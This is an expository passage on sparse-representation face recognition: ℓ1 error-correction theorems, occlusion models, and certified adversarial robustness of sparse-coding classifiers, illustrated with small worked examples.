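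Faces resemble one another and pixel values are never negative, so face photographs have a coherence close to 1. At $\mu = 0.9$ the bound is 1.06, which allows one nonzero entry and so covers only an undamaged copy of a training picture. The five-pixel example has about the same coherence, because A = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and B = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) have an inner product of 0.90 when scaled to unit length. SRC still recovers A and the error of 8 from (1, 1, 1, 1, 9), a solution with two nonzero entries, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

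Using less similar photographs would not help much. A unit-length column of $m$ pixels has an entry of magnitude at least $1/\sqrt m$, and that entry is the column's inner product with a column of $I$. For 10,000-pixel images, $\mu$ is therefore at least 0.01, so the condition covers at most 50 nonzero entries, or 0.5% of the number of pixels.

### The cross and the bouquet

Wright and Ma build the resemblance between faces into their model instead of treating it as an obstacle. Their dense error correction theorem makes these assumptions:

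- The columns of $A$ scatter around a common mean picture $\bar a$ of length 1. Each is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt m$ in every pixel, where $s$ is small.
- The mean picture is spread over the pixels, so that no entry exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt m$.
- The number of columns grows in proportion to the number of pixels $m$.
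- The number of nonzero entries in $x$ grows more slowly than $m$.
- The errors fall on a random set of pixels, a fixed share $\rho$ of the total, and have random signs. Their sizes are arbitrary.

Under these assumptions, for any $\rho$ below 100 per cent, the probability that ℓ1 minimisation recovers both $e$ and every sufficiently sparse $x$ tends to 1 as $m$ grows. The assumption about $x$ is mild for faces, because a higher-resolution camera increases the number of pixels but not the number of photographs of each person.

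Comparing two columns shows why more pixels help. Suppose the true picture is column 1 with weight 1, $s$ is 0.1, and large errors hit 90 per cent of the pixels. Replacing column 1 with column 2 shifts the reconstruction at each pixel by a random amount of about $0.14/\sqrt m$. The error was zero on undamaged pixels, so any shift there adds to $\|e\|_1$. On a damaged pixel, the shift is as likely to shrink the error as to enlarge it, so these changes mostly cancel.

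| Pixels | Added by undamaged pixels | Typical net change on damaged pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | ±0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | ±0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | ±0.13 |

With 100 pixels, the wrong column gives the smaller total about a fifth of the time. With 10,000 pixels, that would require a fluctuation of more than eight standard deviations on the damaged pixels.

Wright and Ma use geometry because the theorem has to rule out every combination of columns at once. They treat the columns of $D$ and their negatives as points in $m$-dimensional space and let $P$ be the smallest convex body that contains them. The pixel columns and their negatives alone would give the cross-polytope, which is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three. All its points have ℓ1 size at most 1. A unit-length photograph with 10,000 equal entries of 0.01 has ℓ1 size 100, so the photographs lie far outside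 the cross-polytope. They also lie close together, like flowers in a bouquet, hence the name "cross-and-bouquet".

The smallest value of $\|x\|_1 + \|e\|_1$ is the factor by which one must scale $P$ to put $y$ on its surface. At that scale, $y$ lies on a face of $P$ whose corners correspond to the columns a minimiser may use. Recovery succeeds if the columns in the true explanation, with their signs, are exactly the corners of one face and are linearly independent. To show that they are the corners of one face, it is enough to find a plane that touches $P$ at those corners and no others. Such a plane is given by a vector $\nu$ whose product with each signed column in use is 1 and whose product with every other column is below 1 in absolute value. The vector $(1, \sqrt5 - 2, 0, 0, 1)$ used for the picture (1, 1, 1, 1, 9) nearly meets this condition, but its product with one unused column equals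 1, so it proves that the total is minimal but not that the minimiser is unique.

On the damaged pixels, $\nu$ must equal the signs of the errors. Suppose a used photograph has 10,000 entries of 0.01 and 9,000 pixels are damaged. The random signs contribute about ±0.95 to the photograph's product with $\nu$. The other 1,000 pixels can add or subtract up to 10, which is more than enough to bring the product to exactly 1. The unused photographs are harder to handle. Their products with $\nu$ also come out near 1 because all the photographs are so alike, and the proof has to bring every one of these products below 1 by adjusting $\nu$ on the undamaged pixels.

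The 2008 preprint proves this only for non-negative weights $x$. That restriction is partly justified physically, because light sources can't contribute negative light. Mixed signs make the problem harder because the columns' common mean cancels. With $s$ = 0.1, the sum of two columns has length about 2, but their difference has length only about 0.14. The journal version, *Dense error correction via ℓ1-minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2010), drops the restriction and covers all sufficiently sparse $x$. This fits SRC better, because SRC doesn't constrain the signs and may need a negative weight to reproduce light from the left using pictures lit from the front and the right.

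### Dictionaries that do not look like faces

Two papers from 2011 prove that ℓ1 minimisation can correct gross errors for other dictionaries. In *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization*, Nguyen and Tran (2011) choose $m$ rows at random from an $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix, such as the Fourier matrix, which describes scanners that measure frequencies instead of pixels. Nguyen and Tran minimise $\|x\|_1 + \lambda\|e\|_1$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the errors $e$ count.

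Their requirement on the number of measurements is

$$m \ge C\kappa^2 k (\log n)^2 ,$$

where $k$ is the number of nonzero entries in $x$, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the orthogonal matrix spreads its entries. If all entries have the same size, $\kappa$ is 1. For the identity matrix, $\kappa$ is $n$, and recovery is hopeless because each measurement records a single entry of $x$ and one gross error wipes it out.

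Nguyen and Tran instead assume that the positions of the errors and the signs of $x$ are random, and they allow the errors to have any signs and sizes. They regard the assumption about $x$ as a convenience for the proof. Their guarantee holds with high probability for one fixed $x$, rather than for every sparse $x$ at once as in Wright and Ma's theorem.

The result can safely be read as showing that the method corrects errors in some fixed positive share of the measurements. The abstract refers to nearly 100 per cent, and the main theorem allows errors in a share of about 0.9. But the paper derives this from a finer theorem that allows at most $C_2\gamma m$ errors for a chosen $\gamma$ below 1, and it gives no value for $C_2$.

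The finer theorem also shows how $\lambda$ affects recovery. A large $\lambda$ penalizes errors heavily. Recovery then needs only about $k \log n$ measurements but tolerates errors in only about one in $\log n$ of them. A smaller $\lambda$ tolerates errors in a constant share of the measurements but requires more measurements by a factor of $\log n$.

The paper also considers slight noise of total length $\sigma$ spread over all the measurements. Without gross errors, the recovered signal lies within $8\sigma\sqrt{n(1 + 2n/m)} + 2\sigma$ of the true one. For $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 5,000, this bound is about $1{,}800\sigma$, so it establishes stability but guarantees little accuracy.

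Li (2011), in *Compressed Sensing and Matrix Completion with Constant Proportion of Corruptions*, proves that a sparse signal of length $n$ can be recovered exactly from $m$ measurements when a positive fraction of them is arbitrarily wrong and the measurement matrix has independent Gaussian entries. The signal may have on the order of $m/(\log(n/m) + 1)$ nonzero entries, which is a constant share of $m$ when $n$ is a fixed multiple of $m$. For a much more general class of measurements, the number of nonzero entries allowed falls to the order of $m/\log^2 n$.

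Li therefore permits a far denser $x$ than Wright and Ma do, but guarantees correction of only some positive share of errors, while they guarantee it for any share below 100 per cent. The cross-and-bouquet theorem remains the relevant one for recognising faces, because photographs of faces lie close together, whereas long columns of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero are nearly perpendicular to each other.

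### From random columns to photographs of people

Real photographs violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Most obviously, the theorem assumes that pixels are independent, but in a photograph of a pale cheek, hundreds of adjoining pixels are all brighter than the mean.

The singular values that Shi and colleagues computed for the whole AR database resemble those of a Gaussian matrix, which seems to favour the model. Wright and colleagues remark that this resemblance recalls the picture of small Gaussian deviations around a common mean. They also note that the Gaussian matrix used for comparison was square and smaller than the database, so its singular values do not show the database's noise floor.

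Even a perfect match in singular values would not prove that errors can be corrected, because error correction depends on how the differences between images are spread over the pixels, which singular values do not measure. Rotating all the images together in pixel space leaves the singular values unchanged, but a suitable rotation could concentrate the differences between two people in a handful of pixels. Covering those pixels would then hide which of the two is in the picture.

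The theorem is also asymptotic, so it gives no usable figure for an 80 by 60 image. SRC's collapse on the Yale faces between 70 and 80 per cent corruption therefore does not contradict the theorem, even though the theorem allows any share below 100 per cent. Wright and colleagues call the good performance of ℓ1 minimisation "largely a *high-dimensional* phenomenon".

The theorem also requires $y = Ax + e$ to hold exactly with a sparse $e$. A real image of a face lies only near the subspace spanned by earlier pictures of that face, and the small difference affects every pixel, so $e$ is not sparse.

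Recovering $x$ does not guarantee recognising the person. The cross-and-bouquet model does not group pictures by person, so two pictures of Paul are no more alike in it than a picture of Paul and one of Quentin. SRC can identify the person from $x$ only if another person's pictures cannot represent the clean image equally well, which requires the subspaces of different people to be distinct.

Suppose Paul's two training pictures are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), each with a different lamp on, and Quentin's only picture is (1, 1, 2). A new picture of Paul with both lamps on is the sum of his two, which is also (1, 1, 2). SRC scales the training pictures to unit length and looks for the combination that matches the new picture with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. That sum is $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ with Paul's pictures and $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$ with Quentin's, so SRC picks Quentin although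 no pixel is damaged. Gaussian columns almost never coincide like this, so the theorem doesn't need to cover this case, but it might arise in a dictionary of similar-looking relatives.

What the theorem does establish is that high coherence alone is no barrier to correcting heavy damage.

### Almost every pattern, or every pattern

Recovery depends on the positions and signs of the errors but not on their sizes, because the test with $\nu$ does not use the sizes. The five-pixel picture A therefore has few enough cases to check them all. With two damaged pixels, for example, there are ten choices of position and four combinations of signs.

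| Damaged pixels | Patterns | Patterns in which SRC recovers A and the error exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 |
| 3 | 80 | 27 |
| 4 | 80 | 11 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |

The one failure with a single damaged pixel occurs when the first pixel becomes darker. If it turns black, the input is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Representing this input as A plus an error of −1 gives a total of 3.24. Representing it as 0.2 times B, which is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1), plus the necessary errors gives 2.88, so SRC chooses B. B is darkest at its first pixel, so a dark first pixel makes A look more like B.

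The weak threshold is the fraction of corrupted pixels up to which ℓ1 minimisation corrects almost all patterns of error position and sign, and the strong threshold is the fraction up to which it corrects every pattern. In the five-pixel example, the strong threshold is zero, although ℓ1 minimisation corrects nine of the ten single-pixel patterns.

Wright and Ma's theorem concerns the weak threshold, which approaches 100 per cent in their model. The strong threshold cannot rise much above one half. If 51 per cent of the pixels in the earlier picture with 10,000 entries of 0.01 all become brighter, the damaged pixels contribute 51 to the picture's product with $\nu$, and the others can subtract at most 49. The product stays above 1, so no suitable $\nu$ exists and recovery fails. The median classifier had the same weakness when an adversary darkened 5,001 of 10,001 pixels.

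Wright and colleagues use this distinction to explain why SRC breaks down near 30 per cent on contiguous blocks and near 60 per cent on scattered pixels. In the comparison of two columns, the changes on damaged pixels cancelled because the signs of the errors were unrelated to the differences between the two pictures. But a dark scarf makes nearly every error negative. If Quentin's chin is darker than Paul's all over, switching from Paul to Quentin shrinks the error at every pixel under the scarf.

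Suppose a scarf covers 1,920 of 4,800 pixels (40 per cent) and the two faces differ by 0.001 at every pixel. If the same number of damaged pixels were scattered and their errors had random signs, switching from the right face to the wrong one would change the total error at those pixels by about 0.04. Under the scarf, the switch can reduce the error by 1.92. It also adds 2.88 at the uncovered pixels, so the right face still has the lower total error. The wrong face would have the lower total if the faces differed more than one and a half times as much per pixel under the scarf as elsewhere.

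The five-pixel picture has the same feature. Ten patterns brighten two pixels, and recovery fails only for the one that brightens the last two, which are neighbours and are where B is brightest.

The 30 per cent figure is an experimental estimate from randomly placed blocks, not a calculated strong threshold, so a deliberately chosen pattern could break the method with fewer pixels.

For (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is A with one black pixel, the sparsest explanation is still A with one error. SRC misses it because it minimises the sum of absolute values instead of counting nonzero entries. For (1, 1, 3, 4, 5), which is A with its last three pixels copied from B, SRC chooses B. A perfect search for the sparsest explanation would do the same, because B explains the picture with two nonzero entries and A needs four.

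Neither failure contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the damage is drawn independently of the dictionary. Someone who copies pixels from B is using the dictionary to choose the damage.

### Assuming that damage is connected

A method that assumes the damaged pixels are connected has to allow for far fewer patterns of damage than SRC, which ignores the order of the pixels. An 80 by 60 image contains about 5.9 million rectangles, but there are roughly $10^{1400}$ ways to choose 40 per cent of its pixels. Wright and colleagues expect that a method that used spatial continuity well could tolerate error rates above 60 per cent.

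Zhou and colleagues label each pixel "covered" or "uncovered" using a Markov random field, a probability model in which neighbouring pixels tend to share a label. *Structured Occlusion Coding for Robust Face Recognition* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2015) gives the model's scoring rule. If the error at a pixel is at most a threshold $\tau$, "uncovered" scores $-\log\tau$ and "covered" scores $\log\tau$. If the error is larger, "uncovered" scores $\log\tau$ and "covered" scores 0. A further term ties each pixel's label to its neighbours' labels.

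With $\tau$ = 0.1, a pixel with a small error scores 2.3 as "uncovered" and −2.3 as "covered", and one with a large error scores −2.3 and 0. Suppose each label's score also gains 1 for each of the pixel's four neighbours with that label and loses 1 for each with the other. A pixel in the middle of a scarf may happen to match the face beneath it. Its error alone would label it uncovered, but with four covered neighbours "covered" scores 1.7 and "uncovered" scores −1.7. The same term causes a mistake on a single corrupted pixel in a clean cheek, where "uncovered" scores 1.7 and "covered" scores −4, so the algorithm keeps the bad pixel in the fit.

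The price of this method's large lead over SRC on the AR scarves is the assumption that damage comes in patches.

Whether the picture (1, 1, 3, 4, 5) is corrected properly depends on that assumption. If A is the truth, the last three pixels form one connected covering, with a single boundary between covered and uncovered pixels. If B is the truth, only the second pixel is wrong, with a boundary on each side. If each covered pixel adds a penalty of 1 and each boundary adds $b$, A's total penalty is $3 + b$ and B's is $1 + 2b$, so a method that minimises the total chooses A whenever $b$ exceeds 2. That choice repairs the three-pixel failure if an object really covered the end of the picture, but creates a new error if the truth was B with one faulty pixel.

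The algorithm that alternates between fitting and labelling can also fail when the covering is large. Wen and colleagues describe how, when a scarf covers more than half the face, the algorithm can treat the scarf as the useful signal and discard pixels of the face in each round. They call the outcome a degenerate solution. The algorithm is also slow because it has to repeat the whole procedure for every person in the database.

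An image can have both connected and scattered damage, such as a scarf in a grainy photograph. *Low-Rank Laplacian-Uniform Mixed Model for Robust Face Recognition* (2019) addresses error images that mix structured and unstructured parts, and it assumes the structured part has low rank. A plain rectangle, for example, has rank one as a matrix of pixel values, however many pixels it covers, because all its nonzero rows are identical. The low-rank assumption therefore suits a plain scarf better than an irregular one.

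Wen and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the likely coverings are known in advance. They intend their method for offices, schools and household surveillance, where people mostly wear the same few kinds of item. It replaces SRC's pixel columns with columns that depict coverings. It represents the new picture as $Dx + Bc$ within a small tolerance, where $D$ now holds only the faces and $B$ holds the coverings. One of their illustrations uses 700 columns for faces, 50 for sunglasses and 50 for scarves. At 80 by 60 pixels, SRC would need 4,800 pixel columns instead of the 100 covering columns. A scarf that covers 1,920 pixels requires 1,920 nonzero entries in SRC's error, but perhaps only a few in $c$.

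The method builds $B$ from pictures of people wearing the coverings. For each picture, it selects the training photographs that have the largest inner products with it, fits the picture with them, and estimates the covered region by the same kind of labelling as Zhou and colleagues use. It keeps the difference between the picture and the fit inside that region and sets everything outside to zero. This works even if the person's identity is unknown. The method then compresses the collected samples into a small set of columns. It also favours solutions that use whole groups of columns, such as one person's photographs together with one type of covering, over ones that mix many groups.

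Wen and colleagues report a significant improvement for large coverings, including scarves over more than 60 per cent of the face. No recovery theorem like the coherence condition supports this result. They cite the fact that ℓ1 minimisation finds the sparsest solution under certain conditions, but adding columns to a dictionary cannot lower its coherence. For faces, the coherence is already too high for the condition to guarantee recovery of a solution with two nonzero entries.

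The sum $Dx + Bc$ also treats a covering as an addition to the face, but a scarf replaces the pixels beneath it. If a scarf of brightness 0.2 hides a chin of brightness 0.6, the covered image minus the uncovered one is −0.4 there. With a chin of brightness 0.8, the difference is −0.6. Each sample therefore contains a faint negative image of the face it came from, and the dictionary needs enough samples to average this out.

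$B$ has no column for a covering that was not sampled, such as a hand or a surgical mask, whereas SRC's pixel columns could describe one if it was small. Wen and colleagues add a rule that rejects the picture if the distribution of residuals over the people in the database does not clearly favor one person. For a door lock, such a rejection is often acceptable, because a person in an unfamiliar mask can take it off and try again.

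## Sparse representations under adversarial perturbation

The recovery theorems for SRC assume that errors fall on random pixels. An adversary can study the dictionary and then choose the change at every pixel, so a certificate must hold for every change up to some size. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, prove such a certificate for changes bounded in ℓ2 norm.

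Their classifier has two parts. An encoder turns a picture $x$, scaled to length at most 1, into a sparse list of coefficients (its code) by solving

$$\varphi(x) = \arg\min_z \; \tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

a problem known as the Lasso. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of using large coefficients. A linear classifier then gives class $j$ the score $W_j \cdot \varphi(x)$, and the highest score wins. Unlike in SRC, the atoms are not training photographs, because training adjusts $D$ and $W$ together to reduce classification errors. There is also no separate error term $e$. Whatever the atoms fail to reproduce stays in the residual $x - D\varphi(x)$.

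### The encoder gap and the certificate

An attacker can change the code by adding new atoms or changing the coefficients of atoms already in use, and the certificate limits both kinds of change.

At the Lasso's solution, the inner product of each atom with the residual has absolute value exactly $\lambda$ if the atom is used and at most $\lambda$ if it is not. An atom's slack is $\lambda$ minus this absolute value. An unused atom with little slack is close to entering the code. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest slack. When it is positive, all but $s$ atoms have a slack of at least $\tau_s$ and are therefore unused.

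The simplest dictionary has one atom per pixel. With this dictionary, the Lasso shrinks each pixel value towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets values of magnitude at most $\lambda$ to zero. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the picture (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) has the code (0.6, 0.1, 0). The residual is (0.3, 0.3, 0.1), so the slacks are 0, 0 and 0.2, and the encoder gap for $s = 2$ is 0.2.

Sulam and colleagues prove that a change of length $\nu$ in the picture moves the reconstruction $D\varphi(x)$ by at most $\nu$. The residual is the picture minus the reconstruction, so it moves by at most $2\nu$, and its inner product with any unit-length atom changes by at most the same amount. If $\tau_s$ exceeds $2\nu$, the unused atoms stay unused. In the three-pixel example this guarantee covers changes below 0.1, although the third atom stays unused until its pixel has risen by 0.2. The guarantee is conservative because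 the proof adds the largest possible movements of the picture and the reconstruction, although the two never move in opposite directions.

The second ingredient is the restricted isometry constant $\eta_s$, the smallest number for which

$$(1-\eta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\eta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

holds for every $z$ with $s$ nonzero entries. It is 0 if the atoms are perpendicular. If it is close to 1, some combination of $s$ atoms nearly cancels out, and a small change in the picture can correspond to a large change in the coefficients. Since the codes before and after the attack use only the same $s$ atoms, the code moves by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$.

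Let $\rho$ be the margin and $c$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. Moving the code by some distance lowers the margin by at most $c$ times that distance. The label is therefore fixed for every ℓ2 change of length up to

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\tau_s}{2},\; \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c} \right\}.$$

For $\tau$ = 0.2, $\rho$ = 0.5, $\eta$ = 0.36 and $c$ = 2, the first term is 0.1 and the second is 0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.1, the smaller of the two. At that radius the code has moved by at most 0.125 and the margin is still at least 0.25. Beyond that radius, new atoms may enter the code, and the proof does not bound their effect on the scores, although the label may stay the same.

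Computing $\eta_s$ exactly is intractable for large dictionaries, but $(s-1)$ times the coherence is an upper bound. Sulam and colleagues use a tighter bound, the largest total of absolute inner products between one atom and $s-1$ others. For a dictionary of face photographs with a coherence of 0.9, the coherence bound exceeds 1 once $s$ reaches 3, and the certificate then guarantees nothing. Their training objective therefore includes a penalty that pushes the atoms closer to perpendicular. Increasing $s$ widens the encoder gap but worsens $\eta_s$, and the best $s$ can differ from picture to picture.

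The bound was tested on synthetic sparse signals, using a dictionary of 120 atoms in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classifier's loss, then brings the perturbation back within the permitted size. No label changed within the certified radius, as the theorem requires, but the bound was somewhat loose.

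### What a larger λ costs

No slack can exceed $\lambda$, so no certified radius can exceed $\lambda/2$. A larger $\lambda$ raises this cap but leaves less of the picture in the code. A unit-length picture has an inner product of at most 1 with any atom, so at $\lambda = 1$ every code is zero and all the classes tie.

Sulam and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2020 on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, with dictionaries of 256 atoms. The model with $\lambda$ = 0.3 reached larger certified radii than the one with $\lambda$ = 0.2, but its codes were somewhat less detailed. They compared both with randomized smoothing at several noise levels and found similar certified accuracy. But the comparison used only 200 test images. With that sample, an accuracy near 90 per cent has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the test can't distinguish methods with similar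 accuracy.

The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little compute. Smoothing has to classify many noisy copies of each image, and its certificates in this test had a 0.01 per cent chance of error. It also needs a different smoothed classifier for each noise level. But smoothing works with any classifier, while the sparse-coding proof requires a linear classifier applied to the exact solution of a Lasso problem.

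A separate theorem in the same paper limits how much the average loss under attack can differ between the training images and the population. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{(d+1)p/m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of pixels, $p$ the number of atoms and $m$ the number of training images. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, 60,000 training images and a dictionary of 256 atoms, this gives about 1.8, which exceeds the largest possible difference of 1. The certificates for individual images do not depend on this theorem.

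The two-part argument extends beyond the Lasso. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) proves a certificate for any representation that, within some radius of the input, keeps a given level of sparsity and changes by at most a local constant times the size of the perturbation. A certified perturbation must again stay within that radius and be too small to overcome the classification margin.

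### A covered picture is too large a change

A picture's energy is the sum of its squared pixel values. Blacking out pixels that carry 10 per cent of a unit-length picture's energy is an ℓ2 change of $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. The cap at $\lambda$ = 0.3 is 0.15, so a certificate can cover the loss of at most 2.25 per cent of the energy. In an evenly lit 28 by 28 picture, that is 17 pixels, or roughly a 4 by 4 square. A scarf that blackens 40 per cent of an evenly lit face is a change of at least 0.63.

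Adding SRC's pixel columns to $D$ would not raise the cap, because the $\lambda/2$ limit applies to every dictionary. SRC can tolerate an error of any size on a few pixels, but the Lasso certificate measures a change only by its total length, so the pixels that an occlusion leaves untouched do not improve the guarantee.

Sparsity can make occlusion worse. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, 2025) studies classifiers that first reduce a picture to its inner products with a few directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the directions along which the training pictures vary most, and its sparse variant also requires each direction to involve few pixels. If a linear classifier follows, the system is one weighted sum of the pixels, so the exact certificates from the two-pixel example apply. The margin is divided by the length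 of the weight vector for ℓ2 perturbations, or by the sum of the weights' absolute values for ℓ∞ perturbations.

Consider two weight vectors of length 1, one with 10,000 weights of 0.01 and one with 100 weights of 0.1, each with a margin of 0.5.

| Certified size of change | 10,000 weights of 0.01 | 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Pixels changed to any value from 0 to 1 | 49 | 4 |

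The sparse weights tolerate ten times as much faint change over the whole picture, but an object that hides a few important pixels can switch the label. Steunou's result is therefore reassuring about faint changes but a warning about occlusion. In experiments with a small nonlinear network after the projection, accuracy under strong attacks fell more gradually with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA, but the exact certificates do not cover that network.

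### Subtracting the attack

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, go back to SRC's idea of removing the alteration before classifying. Adversarial perturbations usually touch nearly every pixel, so a sparse pixel error cannot represent them. Thaker and colleagues instead represent the perturbation with a second dictionary, whose columns are attacks computed on the training images. The altered picture is

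$$x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a ,$$

where the signal dictionary $D_s$ has one block of columns per class, and the attack dictionary $D_a$ has one block for each pair of class and attack type (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). Their method finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of all the blocks. This favours explanations that use few blocks, without limiting how many columns each block contributes. It then picks the class with the smallest residual, as SRC does. It can also name the attack type.

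To explain why an attack on a new picture should be a combination of attacks on old ones, we start with the basic attacks, which are all computed from the gradient $g$ of the network's loss. An ℓ2 attack rescales $g$ to the permitted length. An ℓ∞ attack changes every pixel where $g$ is nonzero by the same amount, with the sign of $g$ at that pixel. An ℓ1 attack changes only the pixel where $g$ is largest in magnitude. If $g$ = (3, −4, 0), these attacks are multiples of (0.6, −0.8, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 0).

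Thaker and colleagues assume that the attacked network is locally linear. A ReLU network, which replaces negative values with zero after each layer except the last, divides the space of pictures into regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant in each. Within a region, all the loss gradients lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes. The gradient at a new picture is therefore a combination of gradients at training pictures in the same region, if there are enough of them. Thaker and colleagues argue that one training picture of the same class is enough, and cite evidence that networks can be trained to have large regions.

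That argument has two gaps. One training picture is enough with two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, because all gradients in a region are then parallel, but with the 38 people of Extended Yale B the gradients can vary in up to 37 directions. The step from gradients to attacks also holds only for ℓ2. Suppose two training pictures have gradients (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), and the new picture's gradient is their sum, (1, 1, 2). Its ℓ∞ attack is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). The two training attacks are multiples of (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), and no combination of them gives (1, 1, 1), because the first two entries of any combination sum to zero. The attack dictionary is therefore better treated as an approximation that needs experimental testing.

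### When the decomposition is guaranteed

The minimisation finds the correct signal block and the correct attack block for every attacked picture in their span exactly when those blocks always give a smaller total than any explanation without them. Thaker and colleagues prove that this holds if the covering radius of the correct blocks is smaller than the angle between their span and the remaining columns.

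For blocks with a single column, the covering radius is the largest angle between any direction in the span of the correct columns and the nearest of those columns or their negatives. Let the correct signal column be (1, 0, 0) and the correct attack column be (0, 1, 0). The direction farthest from both is the diagonal, so the covering radius is 45 degrees. Every wrong column must then be more than 45 degrees from the plane of the first two pixels.

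The correct columns represent the attacked picture (1, 1, 0) with coefficients whose ℓ1 norm is 2. Two wrong columns (0.42, 0.42, ±0.8), at an angle of 53 degrees to the plane, can also produce it, but with an ℓ1 norm of 2.36, so the minimisation picks the correct columns. If the wrong columns are (0.57, 0.57, ±0.6), the angle is only 37 degrees and their ℓ1 norm falls to 1.77, so the minimisation picks them instead. A second theorem has a weaker condition, which restricts the angles only at certain extreme directions. In this example, those are the diagonals of the plane.

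The theorem doesn't limit the size of the attack, because scaling the attack up doesn't move the picture out of the span. But it covers only attacks in the span of the modelled ones, and an ℓ2 threat model allows attacks in every direction, including those outside that span.

### Accuracy against attacks on a different classifier

In 2022, Thaker and colleagues tested the method on Extended Yale B, where pictures of one person lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and on MNIST, where pictures of one digit do not. The undefended networks recognised 96.3 per cent of unaltered pictures from Extended Yale B and 99 per cent from MNIST. This table gives the percentages recognised after PGD attacks. The middle column gives the results when the reconstruction uses only the signal dictionary.

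| Data and attack | Undefended network | Signal dictionary only | Signal and attack dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, ℓ∞ | 15.1 | 79 | 97 |
| Yale B, ℓ2 | 4.2 | 51 | 96 |
| Yale B, ℓ1 | 53.7 | 81 | 96 |
| Yale B, average | 24.3 | 70.3 | 96.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 54 | 77.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 44.1 | 76 | 85.3 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 42.0 | 75 | 86.0 |
| MNIST, average | 28.7 | 68.3 | 82.8 |

The size of the ℓ∞ attack on Yale B is uncertain, because the main text gives 0.02 and the appendix gives 0.1. Identifying the attack type was much harder than identifying the person or digit. The method identified the type correctly in 55.7 per cent of cases on Yale B and 51.9 per cent on MNIST, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three types.

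On MNIST the paper also compares the method with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures. It reports a lead of about 15 points over the best network trained against all three attack types, which averaged 67.8 per cent accuracy. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 73.6 per cent, so the method's lead over the best baseline was 9 points. On unaltered digits the method's accuracy was 94 per cent, five points lower than the undefended network's.

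The main weakness of these results is that the attacks raise the loss of the neural network. Thaker and colleagues report none, in the main text or the appendix, that raises the loss of the reconstruction classifier. Three further attack algorithms, which the attack dictionary did not include, gave a similar average of 82.9 per cent, but they target the network as well. The signal dictionary alone (middle column) contains no model of the attack, yet it recognises 70.3 per cent of the attacked faces, against 24.3 per cent for the network, so much of the damage was evidently specific to the network.

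An adaptive attacker would look for changes that the attack dictionary can't represent. Suppose the dictionaries contain only the right person's column (1, 0, 0), the attack column (0, 1, 0) and another person's column (0.6, 0, 0.8), which satisfies the angle condition. The clean picture is (1, 0, 0). The attack column absorbs any change to the second pixel, however large, and the method still picks the right person. But if the attacker adds 0.6 to the third pixel, the only way to reproduce (1, 0, 0.6) is to combine 0.55 of the right person's column with 0.75 of the other's. The other person then has the smaller residual, so the method picks the wrong person.

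The optimisation inside the classifier would not stop such an attacker either. Sulam and colleagues train their dictionaries by differentiating through 25 steps of a Lasso solver, and an attacker can compute gradients with respect to the picture in the same way. The solver of Thaker and colleagues also chooses blocks one at a time, and a gradient carries no information about these all-or-nothing choices. An attacker could hold the chosen blocks fixed while computing the gradient, much as Athalye and colleagues ignored rounding in their gradient computation. The method has not yet been tested against attacks of this kind. Its 96.3 per cent accuracy was measured on perturbations made for another classifier, and its accuracy under a direct attack could be far lower.

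### Deep networks as layered sparse coding

The Lasso encoder has one layer. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, had already connected sparse coding to deeper networks. They assume that a picture $X$ comes from a chain of sparse codes,

$$X = D_1\Gamma_1, \quad \Gamma_1 = D_2\Gamma_2, \quad \dots, \quad \Gamma_{K-1} = D_K\Gamma_K .$$

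Each dictionary is convolutional, meaning it consists of a few small filters copied to every position in the image. A simple way to estimate $\Gamma_1$ is to take the inner product of the image with every atom, subtract a threshold and replace negative results with zero. Repeating these steps on the result estimates $\Gamma_2$, and so on. A convolutional network with ReLU units performs the same operations, with the filters as its weights and the thresholds as its biases. If images really came from such a chain, an ordinary network would be estimating the codes that produced them.

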